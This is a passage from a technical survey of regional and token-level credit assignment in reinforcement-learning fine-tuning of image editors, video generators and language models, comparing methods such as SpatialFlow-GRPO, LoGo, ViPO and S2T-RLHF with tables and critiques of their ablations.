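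Here $\pi^{(k)}$ is the probability of the step at position $k$. The average keeps the ratio on the same scale for regions of any size. If every log-probability rises by 0.0003, the ratio is 1.0003 for a region of 50 positions and for one of 500. Without the average, the ratios would be 1.015 and 1.16, so a fixed limit would clip large regions much sooner.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of average for text, where answers differ in length, and notes that this average needs clipping limits of a different order of magnitude. The limits in SpatialFlow-GRPO are accordingly small, at 0.0001 and 0.0005. All positions in a region share one ratio, so clipping can't stop the update for half of a shirt while the other half continues to change.

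All of this relies on well-placed boxes. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later method from a different team, avoids hard boundaries because a misplaced boundary gives credit to the wrong positions.

### Results on two image editors

Yang and colleagues trained two editors, OmniGen2 and FLUX.2-klein-4B. For OmniGen2 they used instructions collected for training editors in *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The Flow-GRPO baseline in the ablation used SFReward's whole-image score, so it had the same reward model but no regional signal.

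MultiEditBench tests edits with several targets, using 500 instructions, each specifying two to five changes. GPT-4.1 scores each result from 0 to 10 for agreement with the instruction and for perceptual quality, and the final score is the geometric mean of the two.

| Editor | Training | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits | 5 edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | None | 6.80 | 6.43 | 6.32 | 6.09 | 6.41 |
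| | Flow-GRPO | 7.52 | 7.42 | 7.40 | 7.72 | 7.52 |
| | SpatialFlow-GRPO | 8.18 | 8.19 | 8.04 | 8.03 | 8.11 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | None | 7.84 | 7.85 | 7.99 | 7.73 | 7.85 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 7.98 | 8.06 | 7.99 | 7.84 | 7.97 |
| | SpatialFlow-GRPO | 8.03 | 8.07 | 8.14 | 7.92 | 8.04 |

SpatialFlow-GRPO beat Flow-GRPO by 0.59 points on OmniGen2 but by only 0.07 on FLUX.2-klein-4B, which was already much better before training.

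On general editing benchmarks, the difference between the two methods was smaller for OmniGen2. Its GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.42 to 6.99 with Flow-GRPO and to 7.29 with SpatialFlow-GRPO, a difference of 0.30. Its ImgEdit-Bench score rose from 3.44 to 3.66 with Flow-GRPO and to 3.74 with SpatialFlow-GRPO. GPT-4.1 scores the edits on both benchmarks, from 0 to 10 on GEdit-Bench and from 1 to 5 on ImgEdit-Bench, according to *VIBE* (2026), a paper on another editor.

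The larger difference on MultiEditBench fits the idea that regional credit helps most when an instruction has several targets. But the lead doesn't grow with the number of edits, as it should if that were the whole explanation. On OmniGen2 it is 0.66, 0.77, 0.64 and 0.31 points for two, three, four and five edits. The last figure is the least certain, since only 45 instructions contain five edits.

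GPT-4.1 also evaluates edits by much the same criteria as SFReward: edit success, preservation, naturalness and freedom from artifacts. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a better fit to the criteria that automatic judges use. Yang and colleagues leave larger human evaluations to future work.

### Which parts helped

The paper's ablation adds the parts of the method one after another. The table gives the gains over untrained OmniGen2.

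| Version | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image advantage only | – | – | +0.57 | +0.22 |
| Regional advantage only | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.19 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.26 |
| Mixed, gradual schedule | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| With area balancing | 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.87 | +0.30 |

Some of these steps change two things at once. Mixing appears to add 0.20 points on GEdit-Bench, but that version also switches from weighting regions by area to weighting them equally. A separate scan of the two settings makes it possible to tell the effects apart. These are its GEdit-Bench gains:

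| $\gamma$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.7$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.56 | +0.62 | +0.60 | +0.65 |
| 0.9 | | | | | +0.67 |
| 0.7 | | | +0.79 | | +0.87 |
| 0.5 | | | | | +0.68 |
| 0 | +0.52 | | +0.70 | | +0.75 |

Among the scan's other gradual schedules, one ending at 0.7 with $\gamma = 0$ gave +0.59, and one ending at 0.3 with $\gamma = 0.7$ gave +0.63.

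Mixing in whole-image advantages by lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 added 0.12 points when $\gamma$ was 1 and 0.18 when $\gamma$ was 0, the setting that weights regions equally. Equal weighting added only 0.02 points with regional advantages alone and 0.08 with mixed ones. Most of the apparent gain from mixing therefore came from mixing rather than from equal weighting.

The gradual schedule raised the GEdit-Bench score by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 points at the three exponents where the scan allows a comparison. It changed the ImgEdit-Bench score by −0.01, −0.01 and +0.02, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

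Area balancing looks more valuable, but chance may have favoured the run with an exponent of 0.7. With the gradual schedule, that run gave +0.87, while exponents of 0.5 and 0.9 gave only +0.68 and +0.67. For an object that covers 10% of the image, exponents of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to weights of 25%, 18% and 12%. It would be surprising if such small changes in weight lowered the gain by about 0.2 points when a weight of 50% still gave +0.75. Scores on ImgEdit-Bench also peak at 0.7, but that benchmark tests the same trained editor, so a lucky run would do well on both.

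Yang and colleagues say they repeated the main comparisons with different random seeds, but the ablation and the scan have only one figure per setting and no error bars. A main run took about 640 GPU-hours, so repeating it takes a lot of compute. The reported version is also the best of 14 settings on the benchmark used to compare them, and selecting it this way tends to overstate its advantage.

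Of the 12 settings that mixed regional and whole-image advantages, 11 beat the whole-image version's +0.57 and the other reached +0.56, so the effect of mixing doesn't depend on a single run. Both settings that used only regional advantages scored below +0.57.

### Why comparable scales were not enough

The regional and whole-image rewards came from one model, had the same range and were standardised separately. Even so, regional advantages alone did slightly worse than the whole-image advantage. A mismatch in scale between the two can't explain this, because the purely regional versions didn't include a whole-image signal.

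Yang and colleagues blame local noise, which unconstrained regional rewards can amplify. Mixing with $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the regional errors and adds a whole-image judgement whose errors may differ. Regional scores can also miss qualities such as composition, although the shared factor $q$ retains some information about the whole image.

The shared policy ratio is another possible cause, because the ablation introduces it together with the regional advantages. No version combines that ratio with the whole-image advantage alone. Repeating that comparison with the same ratio in both versions would show whether the ratio is responsible. To test the effect of noise, one could average several independent SFReward scores for each region and see whether purely regional training catches up.

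A similar method did well without mixing in a whole-image advantage. *Edit-GRPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into an edited region and a background. One reward measures how well the edit follows the instruction, and the other how well the background stays the same. The method standardises the rewards separately and applies each only to its own region. The table shows the results on the editor FLUX.1-Kontext. "Unchanged background" is the share of pixels outside the edited region that stay almost the same.

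| Training | GEdit-Bench | Unchanged background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.04 | 57.6% |
| Edit reward only | 6.44 | 52.5% |
| Background reward only | 5.09 | 64.1% |
| Both, merged into one score | 6.15 | 57.9% |
| Both, each in its own region | 6.34 | 60.3% |

Keeping the rewards apart improved both measures more than merging them did. This doesn't contradict the OmniGen2 results, because the edit reward is only partly regional. Training applies it to the edited region, but it comes largely from a vision-language model that is given the complete original and edited images. The method also uses only two regions, so it doesn't depend on finding several objects with the same label. The merged version differs both in how it combines the rewards and in where it applies them, so we can't tell from the table which difference mattered more.

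A better whole-image score may achieve as much as regional credit. Long and colleagues gained 0.90 points on GEdit-Bench with SpatialReward, using one score per image and ordinary Flow-GRPO. On ImgEdit-Bench they gained 0.28 points, compared with 0.30 for SpatialFlow-GRPO. The whole-image baseline in the SpatialFlow-GRPO ablation, which gained 0.57, was therefore far from the best a single score could do.

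Part of the difference may come from how the two reward models combine their scores. SFReward takes the lower of two scores, so improving the higher one does not raise the reward. Long and colleagues tried a similar rule with SpatialReward and found that it corrected severe faults early in training but then stopped helping. A weighted average of the scores within each aspect, followed by a weighted geometric mean across aspects, kept improving the editor for longer. It also agreed with human preferences in 80.3% of comparisons, compared with 77.4% for the earlier rule.

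SpatialReward suggested separate rewards for individual regions as future work, and SpatialFlow-GRPO implemented them with a different reward model. Nobody has yet shown whether regional advantages would still help if the whole-image score were as good as SpatialReward's. This could be tested by replacing the minimum in SFReward with the weighted rule, then training with and without the regional advantages.

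## Blending bounded scores in long video generation

SpatialFlow-GRPO mixes advantages, which have no upper limit. DiffusionNFT requires a reward between 0 and 1, so a method that adds a regional signal to it must fit both scores into that range. LoGo, which Ma and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each score half of the range.

LoGo is for camera-controlled video models, which start from a picture and generate what a camera would see along a given path. Over hundreds of frames, these models fail to keep the scene consistent. A chair changes orientation, a new bookshelf appears, or a subway station turns into a different room. Many of these faults are local. In one of the paper's examples, a door changes while the rest of the building stays consistent, so the whole video still scores well.

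One remedy is to give localised errors more weight in the average. *SPAR* (2026) does this with a fixed total weight and a cap for each position. The video with the bad door then gets a lower score, but that single score still doesn't indicate where the door is. LoGo keeps errors from different places separate.

### From reprojection error to latent patches

LoGo's regional score comes from the reprojection error of each voxel. For voxel $i$, the error is

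$$e_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{(x,j)\in S_i}\Big[\alpha\,\|\hat I_j(x)-I_j(x)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,|\hat D_j(x)-D_j(x)|\Big]$$

where $S_i$ contains every pixel $x$ of every frame $j$ that belongs to the voxel. $I_j(x)$ is the pixel's colour in the video and $\hat I_j(x)$ the colour of the point cloud projected into it. $D_j(x)$ and $\hat D_j(x)$ are the corresponding depths. The weight $\alpha$ balances colour against depth.

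The width of a voxel is a tenth of the scene's 90th-percentile depth. If 90% of the points lie within ten metres of the camera, the voxels are one metre wide. A typical voxel contains about 200 points.

The generator works on patches of the latent, and one patch usually shows several voxels. Training averages the DiffusionNFT loss over these voxels, counting each equally even if only a few of the patch's pixels belong to it. The loss is linear in the reward, so this is the same as giving the patch the average reward of its voxels. If three voxels have rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the patch gets 0.5 and has no effect on training, even though the first voxel is clearly bad.

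A voxel's score also locates an error in space but not in time, because it averages the error over all the frames that show the voxel. If a door looks right for 100 frames and then changes colour, the patches that showed it correctly share the penalty with the later ones.

### One half plus two quarters

Before the averaging, each voxel's reward combines its own error with the error of the whole video:

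$$r_i = \frac12 + \frac14\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar e_i - e_i}{Z_{\text{voxel}}},-1,1\right) + \frac14\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar e_{\text{video}} - e_{\text{video}}}{Z_{\text{video}}},-1,1\right)$$

The bars mark averages over the group of videos generated for the same picture and camera path. The formula subtracts the error from the average, so a smaller error gives a larger reward. Each term has its own normalising constant $Z$.

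A voxel that is 0.8 units worse than average, in a video that is 0.4 units better than average, gets a reward of $0.5 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4$, where one unit equals the relevant $Z$. The push on the generator is proportional to $2r-1$, which is −0.2 here, so training mildly discourages this voxel. With the whole-video score alone, the reward would be 0.7 and the push +0.4, and the generator would learn to reproduce the fault.

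| Voxel | Whole video | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 better | 0.4 better | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| 0.8 worse | 0.4 better | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 worse | 0.4 worse | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 3 worse | 0.4 better | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| 3 worse | 3 better | 0.50 | 0 |

Neither score can move the reward by more than 0.25, so neither can dominate the other. But as the last row shows, even the worst possible voxel gets a reward of 0.5 if its video is at least one unit better than average, so training neither encourages nor discourages the fault. Clipping also gives a voxel three units worse than average the same regional penalty as one that is one unit worse. If $Z$ is one standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, about a third of them lie beyond the clipping limits.

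*Stream4D* (Ban, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also trains with DiffusionNFT but clips later. It standardises three whole-video rewards, adds them with weights, divides the sum by 5 and clips the result once. With equal weights, this rule would give rewards of 0.46 and 0.24 for the second and fourth rows of the table. The severe fault would then get 6.5 times the push of the milder one, compared with 1.5 times in LoGo. But one extreme reward could use up most of the range. Neither paper compares clipping before adding with clipping after.

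### What the regional reward does alone

To test long videos, Ma and colleagues built TrajectoryBench, a set of 2,000 tasks that each pair a starting picture with a camera path. Easy tasks have 80 frames and one camera movement. In medium tasks, the camera makes three movements or passes through a door into a new space. Hard tasks have seven or eight movements and up to 240 frames, and the camera travels far from the first view or returns to the same place from new angles.

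The main measure is reprojection PSNR. It builds a point cloud from every twentieth frame except one, projects the cloud into the omitted frame's view and compares the result with that frame. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which a rise of 1 dB means about 21% less squared error. Epipolar error separately checks whether matching points in two frames lie where the camera's movement allows.

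The table shows how Ma and colleagues built up the method on Lingbot2, a 14-billion-parameter generator. HPSv3 predicts how much people like an image, and the VideoReward column shows the VideoReward model's visual quality score.

| Training | PSNR | Epipolar error | Camera rotation error | VideoReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 1.507 | 13.2° | 0.21 | 5.09 |
| Regional reward only | 19.2 | 1.078 | 11.2° | 0.32 | 4.47 |
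| + interleaved rewards | 19.2 | 1.072 | 8.9° | 0.38 | 4.94 |
| + whole-video term | 19.0 | 1.111 | 8.9° | 0.37 | 5.18 |

The regional reward alone raised PSNR by 2.3 dB, or about 41% less squared error. In SpatialFlow-GRPO, regional advantages alone did slightly worse than the whole-image advantage. At the same time, HPSv3 fell by 0.62.

The drop fits the reward hacking that Ma and colleagues suspect, in which blur and greyer colours lower the error. For example, if a generator moves every colour halfway towards mid-grey, all colour differences between views halve and the squared colour error falls by three quarters, although the scene is no more consistent. For the third generator, Lyra2, the team cut the weight of the colour error from 0.5 to 0.3 to reduce this hacking.

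PSNR has the same weakness because it also depends on squared differences between pictures. Shrinking all differences by 23% would raise PSNR by 2.3 dB. Greyness probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because epipolar error, which depends on the positions of matching points, fell by 28%.

The evidence of hacking is good but incomplete. The drop in HPSv3 is about 30 times its standard error, so chance in the choice of test videos doesn't explain it. But VideoReward's quality score rose in the same run, so the two models' scores conflict on whether the videos got worse. Measuring sharpness and colour saturation directly during training would settle whether the generator used the suspected shortcut.

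Ma and colleagues found that training on the whole-video error preserved quality better, but the reason is also unclear. That reward averages the same pixel errors, so a blurrier and greyer video scores better on it too. The whole-video reward may simply have changed the generator less, since it also improved consistency less. But when Ma and colleagues plotted quality against consistency during training, the blend gave a better trade-off than either reward alone, so a smaller change to the generator can't fully explain the blend's advantage.

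### Interleaving and the whole-video term

The first fix was to alternate the consistency reward with two others. Training runs some steps on the consistency reward, then some on HPSv3, then some on a camera reward that measures how closely the video follows the requested camera path, and then repeats the cycle. Each step uses only one kind of reward, so the three don't need a common scale. The number of steps given to each reward serves as its weight, although steps on one reward can undo part of what steps on another achieved.

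Interleaving raised HPSv3 from 4.47 to 4.94 and left PSNR unchanged. HPSv3 was now used for training as well as evaluation, so its rise was expected and is weak evidence of better quality on its own. The rise in VideoReward from 0.32 to 0.38 is better evidence because VideoReward was not used in training. The camera also followed its path more closely.

HPSv3 steps may work partly by strengthening colours, which could offset the drift towards grey. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), generators that exploit aesthetic rewards tend towards oversaturated colours and extreme contrast. If the two distortions cancel out, colours could look normal even though neither reward measures whether they are right.

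Adding the whole-video term raised HPSv3 to 5.18, slightly above the untrained model's score. It also lowered PSNR by 0.2 dB and raised epipolar error slightly, by about one standard error. VideoReward barely changed. In this test, the evidence that the whole-video term helps therefore comes almost entirely from HPSv3.

Adding the whole-video term may also have weakened the regional term. In DiffusionNFT's usual formula, a single score can move the reward by 0.5. If the regional-only runs used that formula, adding the whole-video term halved the regional term's influence, which might have been enough to let HPSv3 recover. A run with no whole-video term, in which the regional term could move the reward by only 0.25, would separate the effects of the two changes.

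Ma and colleagues tried different voxel sizes, types of region and training algorithms, but always weighted the blended scores at one quarter each and kept the same clipping limits. Their experiments therefore don't show whether equal weights are close to the best choice.

The two scores were also unusually easy to combine. Both measure the same error, one for each voxel and the other for the whole video, so they share units and biases. They differ mainly in spread, which the separate normalising constants correct. Learned patch and whole-video scores can also differ in noise, calibration and the qualities they reward, and LoGo's results don't show that equal quarter weights would work for them. But because both of LoGo's scores come from the same error, the whole-video term can't add an independent judgement of quality. The interleaved rewards provide that instead.

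### Voxels, frames and patches

One could calculate an error for each stretch of 40 frames, each frame, or each patch of a frame instead of each voxel. The table compares these options on the hard tasks, again with Lingbot2.

| Region | PSNR | Epipolar error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 15.3 | 2.034 |
| Whole video | 16.5 | 1.726 |
| Window of 40 frames | 17.0 | 1.666 |
| Frame | 17.0 | 1.531 |
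| Patch | 16.9 | 1.660 |
| Voxel | 17.8 | 1.381 |

All four kinds of region did better than the whole video, and voxels led by 0.8 dB. Finer regions alone don't explain this lead, since patches are much finer than windows but did no better.

Ma and colleagues attribute the voxels' lead to how well the regions match across samples. The generator doesn't follow the camera path exactly, so the same frame or patch can show different things in two videos. Voxels are tied to places in the scene, so small camera errors affect them less. On easy tasks, where the camera has less room to stray, the lead was only 0.4 dB.

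The voxel row appears to come from the version without the whole-video term, because its camera and quality scores match those of the interleaved version in the earlier table. The complete method scored 17.6 on the hard tasks, still better than the scores for the other regions.

In the test of voxel sizes on hard tasks, voxels with widths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 times the scene's depth reached 18.6, 18.7, 18.4, 17.5 and 17.7 dB. The chosen size, 0.1, scored 17.8 dB in the comparison of regions. This 0.9 dB gap is as large as the voxels' lead over frames, which is a reason for caution. The two sets of runs probably differed in some other setting, so their figures are comparable only within each set. The paper's standard errors cover variation between test videos but not between training runs.

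Large voxels may also train the generator to avoid a penalty by keeping low-scoring regions out of view. At a voxel width of 0.5, the camera's rotation error was 14.5°, worse than the untrained model's 13.2°, while at 0.1 it was 9.0°. Ma and colleagues suggest that when a large region has a bad score, the generator can turn the camera less to show less of it. With small voxels, turning less would also hide some with good scores. The error doesn't rise steadily with voxel width, though, since it was only 10.3° at 0.7.

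### Gains across generators and lengths

Ma and colleagues trained three generators on 1,700 real scenes, using groups of 16 videos. Each run took 16 to 36 hours on 64 H100 GPUs. Matching pixels to voxels added only 0.5% to the time per step. The table shows PSNR on easy and hard tasks.

| Generator | Tasks | Untrained | Whole-video reward | LoGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingbot2 | Easy | 22.6 | 22.9 | 23.8 |
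| | Hard | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| UniWorld | Easy | 23.0 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| | Hard | 16.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Lyra2 | Easy | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| | Hard | 17.8 | 19.0 | 19.4 |

LoGo beat the whole-video reward in five of the six rows and matched it in the other. Its total gain over the untrained model was larger on hard tasks than on easy ones, but most of that difference came from the whole-video reward. On Lingbot2, for example, the whole-video reward alone gained 0.3 dB on easy tasks and 1.2 dB on hard ones, while LoGo added a further 0.9 dB and 1.1 dB.

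The results for epipolar error fit somewhat better with the idea that local credit matters more in difficult videos. For Lingbot2, LoGo lowered this error by 6% on easy tasks and 17% on hard ones, compared with the whole-video reward. The reduction grew from less than 1% on easy tasks to 9% on hard ones for UniWorld, and from less than 1% to 3% for Lyra2.

On 100 held-out scenes from the same collection as the training data, the regional signal made a larger difference for Lingbot2. PSNR rose from 13.3 to 14.0 with the whole-video reward and to 16.1 with LoGo. The other two generators gained 0.5 and 0.3 dB from the regional signal, similar to their gains on TrajectoryBench.

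The paper also compares LoGo with VideoGPA and World-R1, two earlier methods that train on one geometric score per video. Over all TrajectoryBench tasks, neither improved Lingbot2 by more than 0.2 dB, whereas the paper's own whole-video reward improved it by 1.1 dB and LoGo by 2.1 dB. The whole-video reward alone therefore accounts for about half of LoGo's lead over the earlier methods.

In a separate test on Lingbot2 with videos of different lengths, LoGo reduced epipolar error by 24% at 80 frames and by 62% at 400. A larger gain would be expected if longer videos dilute local faults, but these figures are for the complete method, so it's unclear how much of the growth comes from the regional term. Ma and colleagues consider videos longer than 400 frames still difficult and think they may need generators with better memory, not just better rewards.

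The team also tried LoGo with Flow-GRPO and with DRaFT, which passes the gradient of a differentiable reward back into the generator. They report that LoGo still outperforms the whole-video reward, but they tested only UniWorld, and some of the differences are small. On medium tasks, epipolar error was 0.764 with LoGo and 0.788 with the whole-video reward under Flow-GRPO, and 0.765 and 0.768 under DRaFT, with standard errors of about 0.01. The untrained model's error was 0.760. Medium tasks are an unfavourable case, since LoGo with DiffusionNFT didn't improve UniWorld's epipolar error on them in the main experiment either. Even so, the evidence that the blend works with other algorithms is much weaker than the evidence for DiffusionNFT.

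### Scenes that move

LoGo assumes a static scene, so a generator trained with it on videos of animals or traffic could raise its reward by making everything stand still. *WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using a whole-video reprojection reward on the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B. The second column in the table is VBench's measure of overall motion, and the third is the share of videos in which a vision-language model judged that the main subject moved as intended.

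| Rewards | Overall motion | Subject moves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.63 | 63% |
| Reprojection over the whole frame | 0.24 | 18% |
| Reprojection without moving subjects | 0.42 | 55% |
| + reward for camera movement | 0.70 | 64% |
| + checklist for the subject | 0.72 | 85% |

Masking the people, animals and vehicles removed the penalty for their movement, but the generator could still make consistency easier by not moving the camera. A reward for camera movement prevented this. The last reward is the share of yes/no questions about the subject's movement, shape and texture that the vision-language model answers "yes".

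He and colleagues standardise the three rewards separately and add them into one advantage for the whole video. Their method separates the moving subject from the background when it scores a video, but not when it assigns credit, so a good background can still reinforce a dog's bad motion. Combining their masks with LoGo's regional credit would address this, although nobody has tested the combination.

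Another option is to reconstruct the movement too. Ban and colleagues model the scene as a cloud of points that can move over time, so coherent movement no longer counts as an error. Slow videos are still slightly easier to reconstruct, so the method also rewards a natural amount of smooth movement. Removing this reward on one generator raised reconstruction PSNR from 20.3 to 24.4 but lowered a vision-language model's score for preserved movement from 0.83 to 0.34. The most consistent videos by PSNR were close to frozen. Ma and colleagues suggest extending LoGo by reconstructing moving scenes, and a regional version would need a similar safeguard against frozen videos.

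## Dividing one score among regions instead of adding a second

LoGo balances its two scores by giving each one half of the available range, and SpatialFlow-GRPO balances its two with a mixing weight. Other methods keep only the whole-sample score and set how much of it each part of the sample receives, so they don't need to match the scales of two scores.

### A map from vision features

ViPO (Visual Preference Policy Optimization), which Ni and colleagues published in November 2025, does this for images and video. It computes the usual group-relative advantage $A_i$ for each sample, then multiplies it by a map $M_i$ that has a weight for every position $p$ in the latent:

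$$A_i^p = M_i(p)\,A_i$$

By default, the map comes from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model that describes each small patch of a picture with a long list of numbers. Ni and colleagues reduce each list to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the patches differ most. Within each picture, they rescale every component $z_j$ to between 0 and 1, invert it, and add up the results:

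$$z'_j = \frac{\max(z_j) - z_j}{\max(z_j) - \min(z_j)}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \lambda_j\, z'_j$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the share of the total variance that component $j$ explains. The method lightly blurs $S$ and changes its resolution to produce the map. For video, it makes a map for each frame.

The inversion gives more weight to patches with low values, which Ni and colleagues say often show the main objects. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the main objects could have high values instead.

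Suppose the three components explain 30%, 12% and 8% of the variance. A patch on a dog with rescaled values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.40. A patch of grass with values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 gets 0.10. If the image has an advantage of +1, the dog patch gets +0.40 and the grass patch gets +0.10.

The formulas don't make each map average 1, so these weights aren't shares of a fixed total. In this example, no position could get a weight above 0.50. If the three components explained 80% of the variance in another picture, its weights could reach 0.80, and that picture might count for more in training even though its quality was no different. ViPO therefore avoids a second reward scale, but the overall size of its weights can vary between pictures. Dividing each map by its average would remove this variation.

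### ViPO against ordinary group-relative training

Ni and colleagues compared ViPO with DanceGRPO, a method much like Flow-GRPO. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 and the video model Wan2.1-14B on VideoReward's scores for visual and motion quality.

| Measure | Untrained | DanceGRPO | ViPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: HPSv2.1 (used in training) | 0.312 | 0.320 | 0.332 |
| Images: PickScore | 22.70 | 22.60 | 22.83 |
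| Images: ImageReward | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Video: visual quality (used in training) | 2.62 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Video: motion quality (used in training) | 0.59 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| Video: VBench total | 80.92 | 80.84 | 81.70 |
| Video: VBench dynamic degree | 52.8 | 45.8 | 63.9 |

DanceGRPO raised the rewards it trained on but slightly lowered PickScore, ImageReward and the VBench total. ViPO raised all of them and increased the amount of motion, which DanceGRPO reduced.

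It is less clear that the map caused the improvement. When Ni and colleagues replaced it with a map of ones, the HPSv2.1 score fell to 0.304, below the untrained model's, even though HPSv2.1 was the training reward. They say this version is equivalent in theory to ordinary training, but that computing a policy ratio for every position adds variance, which only a meaningful map can offset.

Another ablation suggests that results may vary a lot between runs. HPSv2.1 was 0.333 with no blur on the map, 0.332 with the standard blur, and 0.306 with half the standard blur, which is almost as low as with the map of ones. It's hard to see why a little blur would do such harm when none and twice as much both work well. The paper gives one figure per setting, so the run with the map of ones may also have been unlucky.

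Maps from SAM, a model that outlines objects, sometimes gave more weight to the background than to the subject. Training with them still beat DanceGRPO on all three image measures, though only narrowly on two. Giving each image the map of a different image would show whether the map's content matters.

In another experiment, the reward was the redness of the picture. DanceGRPO's subjects sometimes collapsed into unrecognisable shapes, while ViPO's examples turned red but kept their structure. ViPO's small weights may have helped preserve that structure by slowing the training, since the examples compare the methods after the same number of training steps, not at the same redness.

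### A map from the reward's gradient

DINOv2's features show what stands out in a picture, which may not be what affected the reward. In SGA-Flow-GRPO, Yang and colleagues build the map from the reward's gradient instead. If $G$ is the size of the gradient at a position, its weight is

$$S = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{G - \text{median}(G)}{\tau\,\text{MAD}(G)}\right)$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median, so a few extreme gradients hardly affect it. A position with the median gradient always gets a weight of 0.5, which keeps the maps of different images on a similar scale. The constant $\tau$ controls the contrast. With $\tau = 1$, a position two MADs above the median gets 0.12, and a position two MADs below it gets 0.88.

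Regions with large gradients therefore receive little credit. Yang and colleagues chose this formula because they found that large gradients often fall on areas unrelated to the prompt. In Diffusion-DRF, however, the gradient was concentrated on damaged areas. With such a reward, the formula would give the defect in a bad image the smallest share of the penalty.

SGA-Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval after 1,800 training steps, compared with 0.92 for Flow-GRPO after 4,800. The method also computes a separate policy ratio for each patch of the latent, so the map may not account for the whole difference.

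### Sentence shares in text

Language models usually receive one score for a complete answer. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide this score among the sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They argue that dividing a noisy score directly among tokens can amplify the noise, because people judge claims and other meaningful units.

To find the shares, the method deletes one word from a sentence, in up to three different ways, and records how the reward and the sentence's numerical representation change. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector for the sentence. A calculation based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how to split a joint gain fairly, then gives each sentence a positive value $u_i$. The sentence's share is

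$$\omega_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

so the shares add up to one. If the influence vectors are at right angles to each other, $u_i$ is simply the length of the sentence's vector.

Take an answer of three sentences whose vectors have lengths of 5, 3 and 2. The shares are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the answer's reward is 2.0 and the expected reward is 3.0, the whole answer has an advantage of −1. In practice, the method applies the shares to this advantage. For a token with weight $w_t$, which is its part of the sentence's share, the advantage is

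$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

where $\bar w$ is the average token weight and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shares count. The table assumes that the tokens within a sentence have equal weights and that clipping has no effect.

| Sentence | Tokens | Share | Part of the reward | $w_t/\bar w$ | Token advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | Token advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
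|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

Dividing by $\bar w$ keeps the average over all 40 tokens at −1, a normalisation that ViPO's map lacks. Every token keeps the sign of the whole answer's advantage, so training discourages all three sentences, even if two of them are excellent.

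The deletions can show whether a sentence helps or hurts, but the shares may lose this information. If deleting words from the first sentence raised the reward instead of lowering it by the same amount, its influence vector would reverse direction but keep its length, so its share would still be 0.5. If the answer as a whole then had a positive advantage, the harmful sentence would get the strongest encouragement.

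Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers. It rated S2T-RLHF better than ordinary training in about 53% of cases and worse in 36.5%, with ties in the rest. The lead over a version that only reweighted tokens was smaller, about 49% to 42%. They put more emphasis on stability. In their tests with aggressive training settings, token-only reweighting was more prone to instability early in training, while training with sentence shares stayed comparatively stable.

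### Token rewards inside DPO

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, bring separate token-level rewards into DPO. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of a token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let $\hat r_t$ be the token's reward. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t \in \text{winner}}(1+\alpha\hat r_t)\,\ell_t \;-\; \beta\sum_{t \in \text{loser}}(1-\alpha\hat r_t)\,\ell_t\Big)$$

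With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token in the winning answer gets a weight of 1.2 if its reward is +0.4 and 0.8 if its reward is −0.4. Both weights are positive, so the loss directly pushes up the probability of both tokens, but less strongly for the second. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless expect the second token to become less probable over time. The derivation requires positive weights, so a token reward can't reverse the update's direction as a patch label can in Gran-DPO.

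The formula could use rewards from any source, including people who mark individual words. In the experiments, each token's reward was its $\beta\ell_t$ from a model trained earlier with ordinary DPO, so the rewards were derived from preferences between whole answers.

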